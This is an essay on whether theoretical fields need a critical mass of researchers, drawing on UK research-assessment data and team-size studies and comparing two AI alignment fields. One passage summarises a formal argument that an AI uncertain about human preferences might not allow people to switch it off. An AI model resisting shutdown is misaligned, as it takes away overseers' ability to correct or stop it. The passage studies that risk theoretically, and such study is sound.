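# Whether theoretical fields need a critical mass of researchers, as experimental fields do

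## What critical mass means, and the two AI fields it is applied to

In research policy, critical mass is the number of researchers below which a line of research is not viable, or yields much less per person than it would with more people. Experimental fields, whose main products depend on data from equipment, materials or computation, clearly need a minimum number of people. One physicist cannot run a particle accelerator, for example. Theoretical fields, whose main products are concepts, models and proofs, are reputed to need fewer people, and histories of science credit many of their advances to individuals or pairs. Whether they really do need fewer is a practical question for funders, and now arises in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Alignment research includes a small mathematical field, agent foundations, and a much larger and mostly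 experimental one, interpretability. A funder may have good reason to think that one of these fields needs a critical mass, but no good reason to think the same of the other.

### A term from nuclear physics

Physicists coined the phrase "critical mass" soon after the discovery of nuclear fission. In *A reader Inquires*, Reed (2004) could find no earlier use than a French paper of 1 May 1939, in which Francis Perrin put the critical mass of uranium oxide at 40 tonnes. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that may split other nuclei. The US Department of Energy's *Critical mass* defines the term as the smallest amount of material needed to sustain this chain reaction.

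The historian Alex Wellerstein argues in *Critical mass* (2015) that the term causes confusion even within physics. The critical mass of uranium-235 depends on its shape, density and surroundings. A bare solid sphere will react at about 50 kilograms, but 10 to 15 kilograms are enough for a bomb if a heavy casing reflects escaping neutrons back into the metal. A hollow sphere can weigh more than 50 kilograms and not react. Critical mass also does not measure how much energy will be released. The Hiroshima bomb held roughly ten times as much fissile material as the Nagasaki bomb, but only about 1 per cent of it reacted, compared with 18 per cent at Nagasaki.

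Whether a reaction keeps going is thus a separate question from how much each kilogram yields. Policymakers who borrowed the phrase for research have tended to treat whether a group can keep going and how much each researcher produces as the same question.

### Survival and returns

People who argue that good research needs critical mass may be making either of two claims. The survival claim is that research groups below a certain size die out. A member leaves, nobody replaces her, and the subject disappears from the university. The returns claim is that each researcher does more or better work when there are more colleagues around.

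Neither claim implies the other. Suppose a laboratory needs three people to maintain its microscope and cannot keep running with two, but each newcomer beyond three adds the same amount of work as the one before. The survival claim then holds and the returns claim fails. The reverse is true for a circle of logicians who improve one another's work by talking, if each new member raises the output of the rest but two members could carry on indefinitely at a lower level.

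In *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size*, Kenna and Berche (2010) loosely describe critical mass as the minimum size for a group to be viable in the longer term, which is a claim about survival. But they calculate it by finding where an additional post would add most to a discipline's total research strength, which is a question about returns. Their thresholds differ widely between disciplines and are based on ratings of research quality, which are at best indirect evidence of whether a group will still exist in twenty years. The related paper *Normalization of peer-evaluation measures of group research quality across academic disciplines* (2010) gives the two ideas separate names. A group must reach the lower critical mass to remain viable, and beyond the upper critical mass extra staff bring no significant rise in quality.

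The returns claim also has an exaggerated version. According to *Academic research groups* (2015), people went from thinking that groups below a threshold do poor work to thinking that "bigger is always better", although repeated analyses of citation counts had found no evidence for a critical mass of this kind. The data in University Alliance's *Funding Research Excellence* (2011) support a more modest claim. Among small British research units, larger ones may perform better, but the analysts found no further improvement above a certain size. University Alliance lobbies for universities and had a stake in the answer, so independent measurements would be useful.

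Which version of the critical mass claim a government believes affects how it distributes research money. The economic historian Mark Harrison wrote *Does High-Quality Research Require "Critical Mass"?* (published in 2009) in 2003, when British funders were using the phrase to justify concentrating research money on Oxford, Cambridge and London. He regarded whether a critical mass exists, and how large it is, as factual questions. He did not claim to know the answers, but expected them to differ between art history and particle accelerators.

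### Teams, groups and fields

A critical mass also has to be counted within some unit, which could be a team, a group or a field. A team is the people who wrote one paper together. A group is the researchers at one institution in one discipline. A field is everyone anywhere who works on the same questions and can read the work. Kenna and Berche use "team" and "group" interchangeably for the staff whom a university entered for assessment in one subject, so their thresholds are for groups as defined here and don't directly apply to teams or fields.

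A theorist can belong to a field while having a team and a group of only one person. Suppose that a mathematician is the only number theorist at a small college. She writes her papers alone, so her team is one person, and none of her colleagues there can follow them, so her group is also one person. Her field might be forty people in a dozen countries. Her proof uses lemmas that some of them published and notation that all of them share. Two of them referee the paper, and one points out that a step fails for even numbers. She fixes it, and a year later a student on another continent uses the theorem in a thesis. Without the forty, she could perhaps still have written the proof if she had their earlier papers, but the error would have remained and nobody would have used the result.

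Kenna and Berche remark that life would be very difficult for a single experimental physicist, whereas a pure mathematician may do quite well in isolation. This is plausible as a claim about research groups, but it leaves open whether the mathematician could also do without a wider field. Theory may need fewer people than experiment, or it may need them across the field rather than in the same group.

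### Why numbers might matter

Shared equipment is the clearest reason for a critical mass. A laboratory must buy, house and maintain an instrument whether two people use it or twenty, so a small laboratory pays more per person and, below some size, cannot afford the instrument at all. This threshold hardly affects a theorist who needs only a desk, a library and a computer. But theorists also have work that a group can share. Kenna and Berche mention teaching and administration, which may take less of each person's time in a large department, and lecturing takes as much research time from a theorist as from an experimenter.

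The division of labour used in experimental fields carries over only partly to theoretical ones. In an experiment, different people can build the apparatus, run it and analyse the data. Work on a theory can be divided in a similar way once somebody has stated it exactly enough for a colleague to prove one lemma separately. The earlier stage, when nobody knows which definitions are right, is much harder to share out, and a dozen people who attempt it separately may end up with a dozen incompatible vocabularies. Conversation can still help then, but its benefit should level off as a group grows if, as Kenna and Berche assume in their model, a person can keep up effective two-way communication with only a limited number of others.

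Having others check for errors may matter more in theory than in experiment. An experimenter working alone will sometimes get a reading that contradicts a false hypothesis, but a theorist with a false lemma often gets no such warning, and authors are badly placed to notice what their own arguments leave out. Theorists therefore need interlocutors, people who know a theory well enough to question, correct or extend it. A theorist may need only a few, and they do not have to work in the same building.

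Any field, theoretical or not, must also train successors to outlast its current members, and the survival claim applies most clearly here. Researchers never publish much of what they know, such as which approaches they tried and why they gave them up. If only five people share that knowledge and none of them has students, the knowledge is lost when they retire. Theorists have some advantage over experimenters, because a reader can learn a proof from the page decades later if it is written in terms an outsider can understand.

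Finally, more researchers can try more approaches. Harrison studied how Soviet officials in the 1930s and 1940s paid for research on new aircraft engines without knowing which designs would work. Advocates of competition wanted to spread the money over many projects, expecting most to fail and a few successes to be enough. Their opponents disliked the waste and duplication and wanted a few big projects under tight control. Policy cycled between the two. Officials who spread the money ended up with growing obligations and few results. Officials who then concentrated it shut down some good projects by mistake and turned the survivors into monopolies.

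The case for variety also applies to theory, perhaps more strongly, since a theoretical attempt costs little beyond a salary. But it supports having many researchers in a field rather than large groups, since twenty theorists in twenty places may well try more different things than twenty in one department. Variety also helps only if somebody can recognize a success. Harrison blamed the Soviet cycle on the lack of any good test, by markets or by officials, of what the research was worth. Theorists whose work has no near application are in much the same position, and have to rely on the judgement of the few people who understand it.

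### Agent foundations and interpretability

Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents, goals and optimization are. Its researchers want to help align AI systems far more capable than today's, and think this requires a clearer idea of what an aligned agent would be. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey, describes the route they hope to follow. They would first work out what agents have in common, whatever they are made of, then prove which properties an aligned agent must have and which combinations of properties are impossible, and eventually design systems that stay safe when they reflect on themselves.

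Arb Research's list includes *Off-switching not guaranteed*, by the philosopher Sven Neth. The paper starts from a model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, in which a machine is considering an action but does not know the value, U, that a person would place on it. The machine can act at once, which has expected value E[U], switch itself off, which has value 0, or wait and let the person decide. A person who knows U will allow the action only if U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than either alternative. If U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, acting at once is worth 2 and waiting is worth 6.

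Neth gives two reasons why a machine unsure of human preferences might not let people switch it off, despite what this calculation appears to prove. The machine may not value learning in the way the calculation requires, and even if it does, it may not be certain that it will learn what people actually prefer. With the numbers above, for instance, waiting has no advantage once the person misjudges the action four times in ten. Neth made the argument without apparatus or a co-author, but he needed a precise model that others had already published.

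Interpretability researchers explain a neural network's behaviour from its weights and activations. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, often billions of them, and the activations are the intermediate values the network computes for a particular input. No programmer wrote the procedure the network follows, so researchers have to discover it. In what Arb Research classifies as reverse engineering, researchers break a model into interacting components, describe what the components compute, and check that they have the claimed effects. Researchers who work on sparse coding break the activations down into combinations of a few "features" at a time, hoping that each feature corresponds to a concept a person can recognize.

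*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, is an example of reverse engineering. They found that in three language models with six to eight billion weights, the activations for a number lie close to a helix. Distance along the helix tracks the size of the number, while the angles repeat at fixed intervals, such as every ten. The models add two numbers by combining their positions on the helix, much as one adds hours on a clock face. To test this account, they replaced a model's activations with values calculated from the helix and checked how well it could still add. Their team was as small as many in theory, but they needed trained models that other organizations had paid for.

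### How many people work in each

No census of either field exists, and the available counts measure different things. Arb Research estimates how many full-time equivalents (FTEs) work on each research agenda, where one FTE is one person working full time or the equivalent in part-time work. Its 2025 estimates are 100 to 200 FTEs for reverse engineering and 50 to 100 for sparse coding. It estimates 1 to 10 FTEs for each of several theory agendas, including tiling agents (the study of whether a system that modifies itself can keep its goals) and natural abstractions (work towards a theory of how concepts form and translate between minds). It lists eight names and ten outputs for agent foundations itself but gives no FTE estimate.

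These ranges can't be added together because the categories overlap. The researcher Abram Demski, for example, appears under both agent foundations and tiling agents, and several interpretability papers appear under two headings. The survey's compilers spent only about two hours on each entry and say they are not specialists in most of the subjects.

McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, counted by organization instead. The entries in his table add up to 122 FTEs at ten interpretability organizations and 8 at three active agent foundations organizations (5 at Dovetail Research, 2 at CORAL and 1 at Orthogonal). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had another 10, but McAleese lists its technical work as ending in 2024 and classes it as an advocacy organization from then on. On these figures, MIRI had employed more than half of the people in agent foundations,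 so the survival claim has some relevance even to a field that needs no equipment.

The figures are rough. McAleese checked staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made what he calls an intuitive guess. He gave each organization only one category, so all 40 safety researchers at the AI company Anthropic are counted under interpretability, while Google DeepMind's interpretability team is counted as miscellaneous. One commenter noticed that the figures for past years were much higher than in an earlier edition, and inferred that the current total for technical AI safety might be 50 to 100 per cent too low. McAleese attributed the increase partly to a longer list of organizations and partly to a simpler method of filling in earlier years.

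Conference papers are a third measure. According to a 2026 count, the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 657 papers on interpretability and 27 on agent foundations from 2019 to 2026. The count used a language model to classify titles and abstracts, and it was made before that year's NeurIPS. The ratio is 24 to 1, against about 15 to 1 in McAleese's table. The count leaves out preprints, workshop papers and forum posts, which probably understates agent foundations more, since several of the ten outputs that Arb Research lists for it are forum posts. But even if the true number of agent-foundations papers were three times as high and the interpretability count were complete, interpretability would still have about eight times as many.

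## Measured group-size thresholds across disciplines

Kenna and Berche have published group-size thresholds for about 25 academic disciplines, and their threshold for pure mathematics is far lower than the one for physics. Whether this difference directly supports the idea that theorists need fewer colleagues than experimenters depends on how they calculated the thresholds.

### A model of groups as pairs of colleagues

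The model starts with a group of N researchers at one university. Each contributes an average strength, a, which covers talent, equipment, teaching load, outside collaborators and everything else that does not depend on exchanges within the group. Each pair of colleagues who talk to one another contributes a further amount, b. A group of N people contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so its total strength is

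S = aN + bN(N − 1)/2.

The number of pairs in a group grows faster than the number of people. Four people make 6 pairs, and eight make 28. Kenna and Berche define quality as strength per head, s = S/N, which equals a + b(N − 1)/2, so quality rises linearly with group size. If conversation added nothing, b would be zero and quality would be the same at every size.

Since nobody can keep up with an unlimited number of colleagues, the straight line cannot go on for ever. Kenna and Berche assume that above some size N_c, the upper critical mass, a group breaks up into subgroups. Each subgroup has αN_c members on average, where α is a constant, and people talk mainly to others in their own subgroup. A newcomer then brings links to one subgroup instead of to everybody. The subgroups may also help each other, with a strength β for each pair of subgroups. If there are n = N/(αN_c) of them, the total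 is

S = aN + bN(αN_c − 1)/2 + βn(n − 1)/2.

Dividing by N gives a second straight line for quality, with a slope of β/(2α²N_c²). Because N_c is squared in the denominator, quality should be almost flat above the breakpoint in disciplines with a large N_c.

To compare the model with data, Kenna and Berche fit two lines, s = a₁ + b₁N below N_c and s = a₂ + b₂N above it. The lines must meet at the breakpoint, so N_c = (a₂ − a₁)/(b₁ − b₂).

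### What the lower critical mass means

The lower critical mass, N_k, is the group size at which a new post adds as much total strength as it would in a large group. Suppose that quality in some discipline is s = 10 + 3N for groups of up to N_c = 12 members, and stays at 46 in all larger groups. Below N_c, total strength is S = 10N + 3N², which grows at a rate of 10 + 6N per added member. The rate is 28 in a group of three, 46 in a group of six and 64 in a group of nine. In a large group it is always 46, because a newcomer matches the average and doesn't change anyone else's work. A funder therefore gains more by adding a post to the group of nine than to a large group, and less by adding it to the group of three. N_k is six in this example, half of N_c.

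Strictly, these rates apply to adding a small fraction of a post. A whole new member adds 13 for her own work and 6 for each colleague she joins, for a total of 31, 49 or 67 in groups that had three, six or nine members. Counting whole members lowers the break-even size to 5.5.

In the example, a group's quality rises steadily from 25 with five people to 28 with six and 31 with seven, with no jump at six. N_k is a rule for allocating posts, and Kenna and Berche did not calculate it from records of groups that closed. They nevertheless describe groups below it as vulnerable to extinction, and Jump (2010) wrote in *Truth in numbers*, a news report on their work, that such groups are unstable and tend to do lower-quality research. Kenna, Berche and two colleagues were more careful in *Academic research groups*, where they wrote that critical mass marks no step from low to high quality and is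 "not directly perceptible or measurable".

The rule makes more sense as a comparison between enlarging a group and closing it. In the example, total strength is highest when everyone works in a group of at least 12. A group of nine can reach that maximum by taking in three people from a very large group or by sending all nine of its members to one. Either change raises total strength by 81. For a group of three, the same gain requires nine people to move in or three to move out. Closing a group therefore takes fewer moves than enlarging it if it has fewer than six members, and more if it has over six. Kenna and Berche (2010) give a general version of this calculation in *The extensive nature of group quality*, but they go on to advise small groups to grow.

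N_k is exactly half of N_c only if quality is flat above the breakpoint. If quality is still rising there, a newcomer to a large group also improves the work of everyone already in it, and this benefit grows with the size of the group. Kenna and Berche (2011), in *Statistics of statisticians*, put quality in applied mathematics at about 5 + 2.5N below a breakpoint of 12 and 32 + 0.4N above it. On those figures, an extra post in a group of 20 raises the group's total quality at a rate of 48, and a small group needs between eight and nine members, not six, to gain as much. To match a group of 40, it needs about 12. In a group of 80, the size of the largest that British universities entered, the rate is 96, which no group below the breakpoint can match. These sizes are rough because the fitted values have wide margins of error, but the advice to favour medium-sized groups over large ones is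 still much less secure in applied mathematics than N_k = N_c/2 suggests.

### The ratings and the thresholds

The data come from the UK's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, which the government used to distribute research money. Universities chose which staff to enter in each of 67 subjects, and panels of experts graded their research from four stars ("world-leading") down to unclassified. Kenna and Berche used the English funding formula to turn each group's grades into a single score, s. The formula gave four-star work seven times as much money as two-star work, and gave three-star work three times as much as two-star work. If p₄, p₃ and p₂ are the percentages of a group's work in each grade, then s = p₄ + (3/7)p₃ + (1/7)p₂. A group with 20 per cent of its work at four stars, 40 per cent at three and 30 per cent at two scores about 41 out of 100.

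Of the 45 applied mathematics groups, which had between 1 and 80 staff, 16 fell below the fitted breakpoint and 29 above it. When the funders raised the weight on four-star work in 2010, Kenna and Berche repeated the calculation, and N_k moved only from 6.2 to 6.3. A comparison with France was less informative because French assessors graded larger units and the data were too coarse to show a breakpoint.

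The table gives N_k for selected disciplines, with Kenna and Berche's margins of error. The upper critical mass is always twice N_k. The last column gives the share of the variation in quality that the fitted line or lines account for.

| Discipline | Groups | N_k | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure mathematics | 37 | 2 or less | 29% |
| French, German, Dutch and Scandinavian languages | 62 | 3.2 ± 0.4 | 50% |
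| Agriculture, veterinary and food science | 30 | 4.9 ± 1.4 | 52% |
| Economics and econometrics | 35 | 5.3 ± 1.4 | 59% |
| Applied mathematics | 45 | 6.2 ± 0.9 | 74% |
| Statistics and operational research | 29 | 9 ± 3 | 60% |
| Philosophy and theology | 80 | 9.5 ± 1.5 | 50% |
| Biology | 51 | 10.4 ± 1.6 | 54% |
| History | 83 | 12.4 ± 2.3 | 50% |
| Physics | 42 | 12.7 ± 2.4 | 53% |
| Law | 67 | 15.4 ± 1.9 | 71% |
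| English language and literature | 87 | 15.9 ± 1.4 | 74% |
| Chemistry | 31 | 18.1 ± 6.4 | 62% |
| Medical sciences | 82 | 20.4 ± 4.0 | 28% |
| Business and management | 90 | 23.8 ± 3.8 | 60% |

The best evidence here for a difference between theory and experiment is the comparison of applied mathematics with physics. The two disciplines are closely related, but the physics threshold is about twice as high, and the margins of error do not overlap. The comparison only roughly separates theorists from experimenters, however. Most of the physics entries were experimental, but universities entered some theoretical physicists under physics and others under applied mathematics, which also included applied mathematicians who are not physicists. Physics World's *Why 13 and 25 are magic numbers for physicists* nevertheless presented the two upper critical masses as the best group sizes for theorists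 and experimenters.

Kenna and Berche did not find a clear threshold in every discipline. They left out engineering because they could see no pattern in it. In computer science they found three candidate breakpoints that fitted almost equally well, with N_k at 5.6, 16.3 or 24.6. They suggest that the discipline combines several kinds of research, from the formal to the empirical, each with its own threshold. That may be right, but they did not test it by sorting the researchers by kind of work.

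### High thresholds in fields without laboratories

Laboratories do not appear to be the main reason researchers need colleagues. Some disciplines without them have among the lowest thresholds, but law and English have higher thresholds than physics, and history has about the same. Agricultural science, which needs laboratories, has a threshold of about five, although its data do not rule out a straight line with no breakpoint.

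Not all of these fields are theoretical as defined here, since historians depend on archives and legal scholars on cases and statutes. Philosophy is a better test because it produces concepts and arguments, although the figure also includes theology. Its N_k of 9.5 is well above that of applied mathematics. It is below that of physics, but the error margins overlap.

Kenna and Berche interpret N_c as the number of colleagues with whom a researcher can communicate meaningfully. If so, a scholar of English can do so with about 32 colleagues and a scholar of French or German with only about 6, a difference that is hard to explain. *Do too many researchers spoil the outcome?* (Jump, 2012) reports that Kenna declined to speculate about disciplines he did not know. He suggested that physics has a higher figure than mathematics because experiments often require many people to work together, but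 that cannot explain the figure for English.

The thresholds may partly reflect how universities organize departments. An English department may need specialists in every period, and it may employ many lecturers because it has many students. The most highly rated English departments would then be large even if the medievalists seldom discussed research with anyone else. Teaching could also produce the slope directly. Kenna and Berche count teaching load as part of a, the strength of an individual, and treat a as unrelated to group size, N. But if people in larger departments have more time for research, a rises with N, and the fitted slope will include that improvement as if it came from conversation.

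These high values cast doubt on the general claim about theory. If N_k measures how much researchers depend on their colleagues, then many people who work without apparatus depend on them as much as physicists do. If it measures something else, such as the breadth of a department, then the low values for mathematics are not evidence that mathematicians can manage with few colleagues. At most, the table supports a claim about mathematics alone, and the figure for pure mathematics has its own problems.

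### The inferred figure for pure mathematics

Kenna and Berche found no breakpoint in pure mathematics. A single straight line fits the data best, with quality at about 28 + 0.5N. Their model predicts a single line if the groups are all above N_c or all below it. They took all the groups to be above N_c because the line is shallow and starts high, much like the line for large groups in applied mathematics. The smallest group in the data had four members, so they concluded that N_c is four or less and N_k two or less.

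The figure of two thus depends on an analogy with another discipline and on the size of one group. No university entered a group of one, two or three pure mathematicians, so nobody observed how groups that small perform. The absence of such groups is a little surprising if pure mathematicians do well on their own. Physics and applied mathematics each included a group of one.

In chemistry, the inference depends heavily on judgement. The data again do not clearly show a breakpoint, since a single line accounts for 60 per cent of the variation and two lines for 62 per cent. The smallest chemistry group had ten members, and Kenna and Berche suggest that most smaller groups had already disappeared. They report an N_k of 18, with a wide margin of error. This is one of the highest values in their list, but the evidence of a breakpoint is also weak for the field with the lowest value. The chemistry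 line is steeper, which gives them some reason to treat the two fields differently, but the data do not show how small groups behave in either field.

Scores in pure mathematics also keep rising with group size, whereas they would level off if four colleagues were enough. On the fitted line, a group with 30 more members scores about 15 points higher. In physics, the same increase above the breakpoint adds only 1.5 points. Kenna and Berche attribute the continued rise in disciplines with a low N_c to cooperation between subgroups, so even their explanation implies that pure mathematicians benefit from having more than a handful of colleagues.

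As further support, Kenna and Berche point out that most pure mathematics papers have one or two authors. But author counts measure the size of teams, and two co-authors may rely on many colleagues who are not listed, so a claim that pure mathematics needs very small groups would need better evidence. In Jump's report, Kenna himself dismissed the idea that pure mathematicians cannot communicate with more than four people. He and his co-authors later accepted in *Academic research groups* that the critical mass of pure mathematics may be unmeasurable, which seems the safest conclusion.

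### Other explanations for the pattern

The breakpoints may not exist, because two straight lines will fit almost any curve that bends. For applied mathematics, Kenna and Berche's two lines account for 74 per cent of the variation in quality, but a logarithmic curve with no breakpoint accounts for 73 per cent. In statistics and operational research, a cubic curve does slightly better than the two lines. Their statistical test for applied mathematics rules out a single straight line but not a smooth curve. They prefer the two lines because these follow from a model of how researchers interact, and because they know of no way to extract a critical mass from the alternatives. The second reason is persuasive only to someone who already believes that a critical mass exists.

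The choice of curve affects the advice to funders. On the logarithmic curve for applied mathematics, an extra post always adds more to a larger group, at a rate of about 45 in a group of 12 and 62 in a group of 40. A funder who trusted that curve would concentrate posts in the biggest groups, the opposite of what Kenna and Berche recommend.

A single group can also shift the estimated breakpoint considerably. When Kenna and Berche first analysed statistics and operational research, quality rose with group size up to about 24 people and then appeared to fall. The largest entry, with 30 people, was a joint submission from Edinburgh and Heriot-Watt universities. They reasonably removed it because it was not one cohesive group, and the breakpoint moved to about 17.

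Even a well-established link between size and quality could arise because good groups grow, not because larger groups do better work. Analysts who studied the same 2008 exercise for the lobby group University Alliance proposed that strong small units attract money and staff, while weak large ones lose them and shrink. They called this a hypothesis, but the lobby group says in its foreword that their report "demonstrates conclusively" that quality drives size. Ratings from a single date cannot establish whether size drives quality or quality drives size.

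Kenna and Berche reply that if higher quality mainly made groups grow, size and quality would rise together until quality reached its maximum, with no earlier breakpoint. But that growth might be proportional to a group's current size. If a group doubled in size for every ten points of quality, a plot of quality against size would rise steeply among small groups and ever more slowly among large ones. The logarithmic curve for applied mathematics has almost exactly this shape, so its bend is not evidence against reverse causation.

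Prestige could have a similar effect. Strong researchers may prefer famous universities, which also tend to have large departments, and assessors may rate famous or large departments generously. Kenna and Berche argued that each of these should produce a sustained rise, not a breakpoint. They added that breakpoints also appear in philosophy, archaeology and modern languages, where assessors are unlikely to share the habits of physicists.

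Their first answer overlooks that prestige can stop rising with group size once all the larger groups are at prestigious universities. In a hypothetical case, every group at an old university scores 50 and every group at a new one scores 20, whatever its size. The smallest groups are all at new universities, the proportion at old ones increases with size, and all groups above 15 members are at old ones. Average quality then rises steadily with size and levels off at 15, although no one has gained anything from a colleague.

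The real data somewhat resemble this pattern. Kenna and Berche list every group in statistics and operational research. Three of the four smallest, with scores between 19 and 23, were at Greenwich, Plymouth and London Metropolitan, all of which grew out of polytechnics. Oxford had one of the largest groups and the highest score, 63. Some exceptions favour neither explanation. St Andrews scored 36 with seven people, while the joint Edinburgh and Heriot-Watt entry scored 31 with 30.

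Survivorship could also bias the data in either direction. Weak small groups may have closed before 2008, leaving better ones than usual, so that the data understate the disadvantage of being small. Universities also decided whom to enter, so a "group" of six may be six people picked from a department of fifteen, who could still talk to the other nine. Testing whether groups below N_k are in danger of extinction would require following them over time. Kenna and Berche cite research on co-author networks in condensed matter physics, in which teams above and below about 20 members differed in how long they lasted, and note that this size is close to their N_c for physics. But those teams were not groups at one university, and N_c is the upper critical mass, whereas the warning about extinction concerns the lower one, N_k.

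Ratings from one year can't separate the value of conversation from the effects of money, recruitment and reputation, so colleagues may still be important. Separating these effects requires cases in which groups lost members for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work.

### Studies with other measures

Researchers who count papers or citations have seldom found thresholds. Cohen (1991), in *Size, age and productivity of scientific and technical research groups*, reviewed empirical studies and concluded that output is proportional to group size, with no reliable evidence that any particular size maximizes output per person. University Alliance's analysts examined eight subjects and found no significant correlation between size and either papers per researcher or citation impact. Van der Wal, Fischer and colleagues (2009), in *Is bigger necessarily better for environmental research?*,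 found that productivity per scientist at environmental research institutes fell as sites became larger.

*Research groups* (Cook et al., 2015), the most detailed of these studies, used data from 398 leaders of biology laboratories at British universities. Each group consisted of one leader with her postdocs, students and technicians. The groups had about seven members on average, and were much smaller than the units in the Research Assessment Exercise. Larger groups published more papers, but groups twice as large published only about 50 per cent more. Group size accounted for just 2 per cent of the variation in the standing of the journals where the papers appeared.

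The data fit a straight line in which a group produces about ten papers in five years, plus roughly two for each member other than the leader. A group of five would then produce about 18 papers, or 3.5 per person, and a group of eleven about 29, or 2.6 per person. Each additional member contributes the same amount, so the falling output per person does not mean that large laboratories were inefficient. Cook et al. conclude that the leader contributes more than anyone else, and that funders would get more papers by supporting more leaders with small groups. They caution that appointing more leaders would probably lower the average quality of leaders.

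These results are hard to compare with Kenna and Berche's because papers, citations and expert ratings measure different things. *Academic research groups* reports a correlation of only 0.48 between a group's citation impact and its rated quality in physics, and none above 0.60 in any discipline that Kenna, Berche and their colleagues tested. They conclude that citations are a poor substitute for expert judgement. But the experts may have been responding partly to size or reputation. Resolving this would require a third measure that both sides accept.

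A broader review gives no more support for a universal threshold. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* (Hernandez-Villafuerte, Sussex and colleagues, 2017) examined 60 studies of biomedical research and overlapping fields. Whole universities and institutes more often gained from size than lost by it, but some studies found no effect, a loss, or a gain that became a loss beyond a certain size. Fewer studies covered individual laboratories and projects, and their results were mixed. The reviewers recommend that funders decide case by case.

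Almost all of this research concerns laboratory and field sciences. The evidence on theoretical groups comes mainly from the British ratings for mathematics. Repeating that analysis would be difficult because the Research Excellence Framework, which replaced the Research Assessment Exercise in 2014, merged pure mathematics, applied mathematics, statistics and operational research into one subject.

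The numbers are uncertain, but they have been part of a dispute about policy. Kenna and Berche argued in *Critical masses for academic research groups* (2011) that governments have no justification for concentrating money in ever fewer large universities, and should help medium-sized groups reach the upper critical mass. Harrison predicted that British policy would swing from critical mass to competition and back, as Soviet policy had. He also argued that officials have no good test of what research is worth. This challenges Kenna and Berche too, because their method assumes that the official ratings are reasonably reliable. If the ratings favour established departments, a funder who follows the thresholds will also give those departments an advantage.

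Group size may also affect whether people stay in research. The University of Copenhagen's *Larger research groups can hamper academic survival* (2025) describes a study by Roberta Sinatra and colleagues that used data on more than 1.5 million researchers. Among trainees who stayed in academia, those from larger groups tended to publish more papers and receive more citations than those from smaller groups. But trainees from larger groups were less likely to stay, and Sinatra suggests this may be because they had to compete for their mentor's attention.

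The higher citation counts may reflect attrition rather than better training in large groups. If a large group loses more of its weaker trainees, those who remain will look better on average even if the training made no difference. For a small field, the lower survival rate may matter more, because a group can produce a few highly cited researchers and still leave the field without enough successors.

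## Team size and the kind of advance a paper makes

Every published paper lists its authors, so there is far more evidence about the size of teams than about the size of groups or fields. This evidence can help show whether theorists work in smaller teams than experimenters, and whether small teams make a different kind of advance from large ones.

### How teams have grown

Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi (2007), in *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge*, counted authors per paper in the Web of Science, a database of journal articles. The table gives their averages for selected fields in the first and last five years of their data, which begin in 1955 for the sciences, 1956 for economics and 1975 for philosophy.

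| Field | Authors per paper, first five years | Authors per paper, 1996–2000 | Papers with co-authors, first five years | Papers with co-authors, 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 2.02 | 4.39 | 57% | 87% |
| Biology | 1.84 | 4.00 | 55% | 90% |
| Physics | 1.72 | 4.05 | 49% | 85% |
| Chemistry | 2.20 | 3.69 | 76% | 92% |
| Mathematics | 1.22 | 1.84 | 19% | 57% |
| Economics | 1.10 | 1.71 | 9% | 52% |
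| Philosophy | 1.05 | 1.06 | 5% | 5% |

In the late 1950s, four out of five mathematics papers had a single author. By the late 1990s most had at least two, although few mathematicians had any equipment to share. But their teams stayed small: the average co-authored paper had an estimated 2.5 authors in mathematics, compared with 4.6 in physics. Team sizes differed similarly within physics. Between the early 1960s and the late 1990s, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.4 to 2.3 in mathematical physics, and from 2.5 to 5.4 in nuclear physics.

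Theorists therefore write in smaller teams than experimenters, but being theoretical does not determine a field's team size. Economists, who seldom need laboratories, took up co-authorship about as fast as mathematicians, while philosophers hardly took it up.

In the late 1950s, co-authored mathematics papers also received on average 2.5 times as many citations as single-author papers, while in physics there was almost no difference. By the late 1990s the ratio was about 1.7 in both fields. These ratios don't prove that co-authors improve a theorist's work, because the few mathematicians who collaborated in the 1950s may have been unusually able or well connected. That would also explain why their advantage shrank as collaboration became more common.

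In science and engineering, Wuchty and colleagues found that teams were only about 2 per cent larger when a subfield had twice as many researchers. The growth of fields could account for at most 9 per cent of the growth in team size. Changing customs may account for some of the rest, since a colleague who would have been thanked in a footnote in 1955 might have expected to be a co-author in 2000.

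### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones has proposed a reason for teams to grow even where nobody needs equipment. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008), he argues that as a field accumulates results, newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute. They can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or specialize more narrowly, which makes them rely more on other people.

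In *As Science Evolves*, Jones expresses this as a fraction. Someone who has time to learn Q of a field's P papers knows a share Q/P of the field, and that share halves when P doubles. For example, a mathematician who can learn 2,000 papers knows 20 per cent of a field with 10,000 papers, but 5 per cent once it has 40,000. If a new theorem requires two particular results, and she has picked her reading at random, the chance that she knows both falls from 4 per cent to 0.25 per cent. Real mathematicians choose their reading better than that, but as a field grows, the two results are still more likely to be known to different people.

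The argument's main weakness is that it ignores how theorists condense knowledge as well as add to it. Students today learn calculus from a textbook without reading the papers in which mathematicians developed it. The argument depends on how much a person must learn before contributing, and that may grow much more slowly than the number of papers. Philosophy also fits the argument poorly, since its literature has grown for decades while philosophers have continued to work alone.

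Long-run trends are a poor test of whether mathematicians collaborate more because there is more to know, since travel, communication and authorship customs changed while the literature grew. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2016), in *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry*, used the collapse of the Soviet Union as a better test, because it suddenly gave Western mathematicians access to a large body of unfamiliar work. Soviet mathematicians had been much stronger in some subfields than in others. Better communications should have enlarged teams about equally in both kinds of subfield, whereas the growth of knowledge should have enlarged them more where the Soviets had been strong.

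They did grow more there after 1990. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (2013), Agrawal and his co-authors also report that citations of Soviet work increased more among researchers in these subfields than among those in other subfields, as expected if they were using the previously hidden work.

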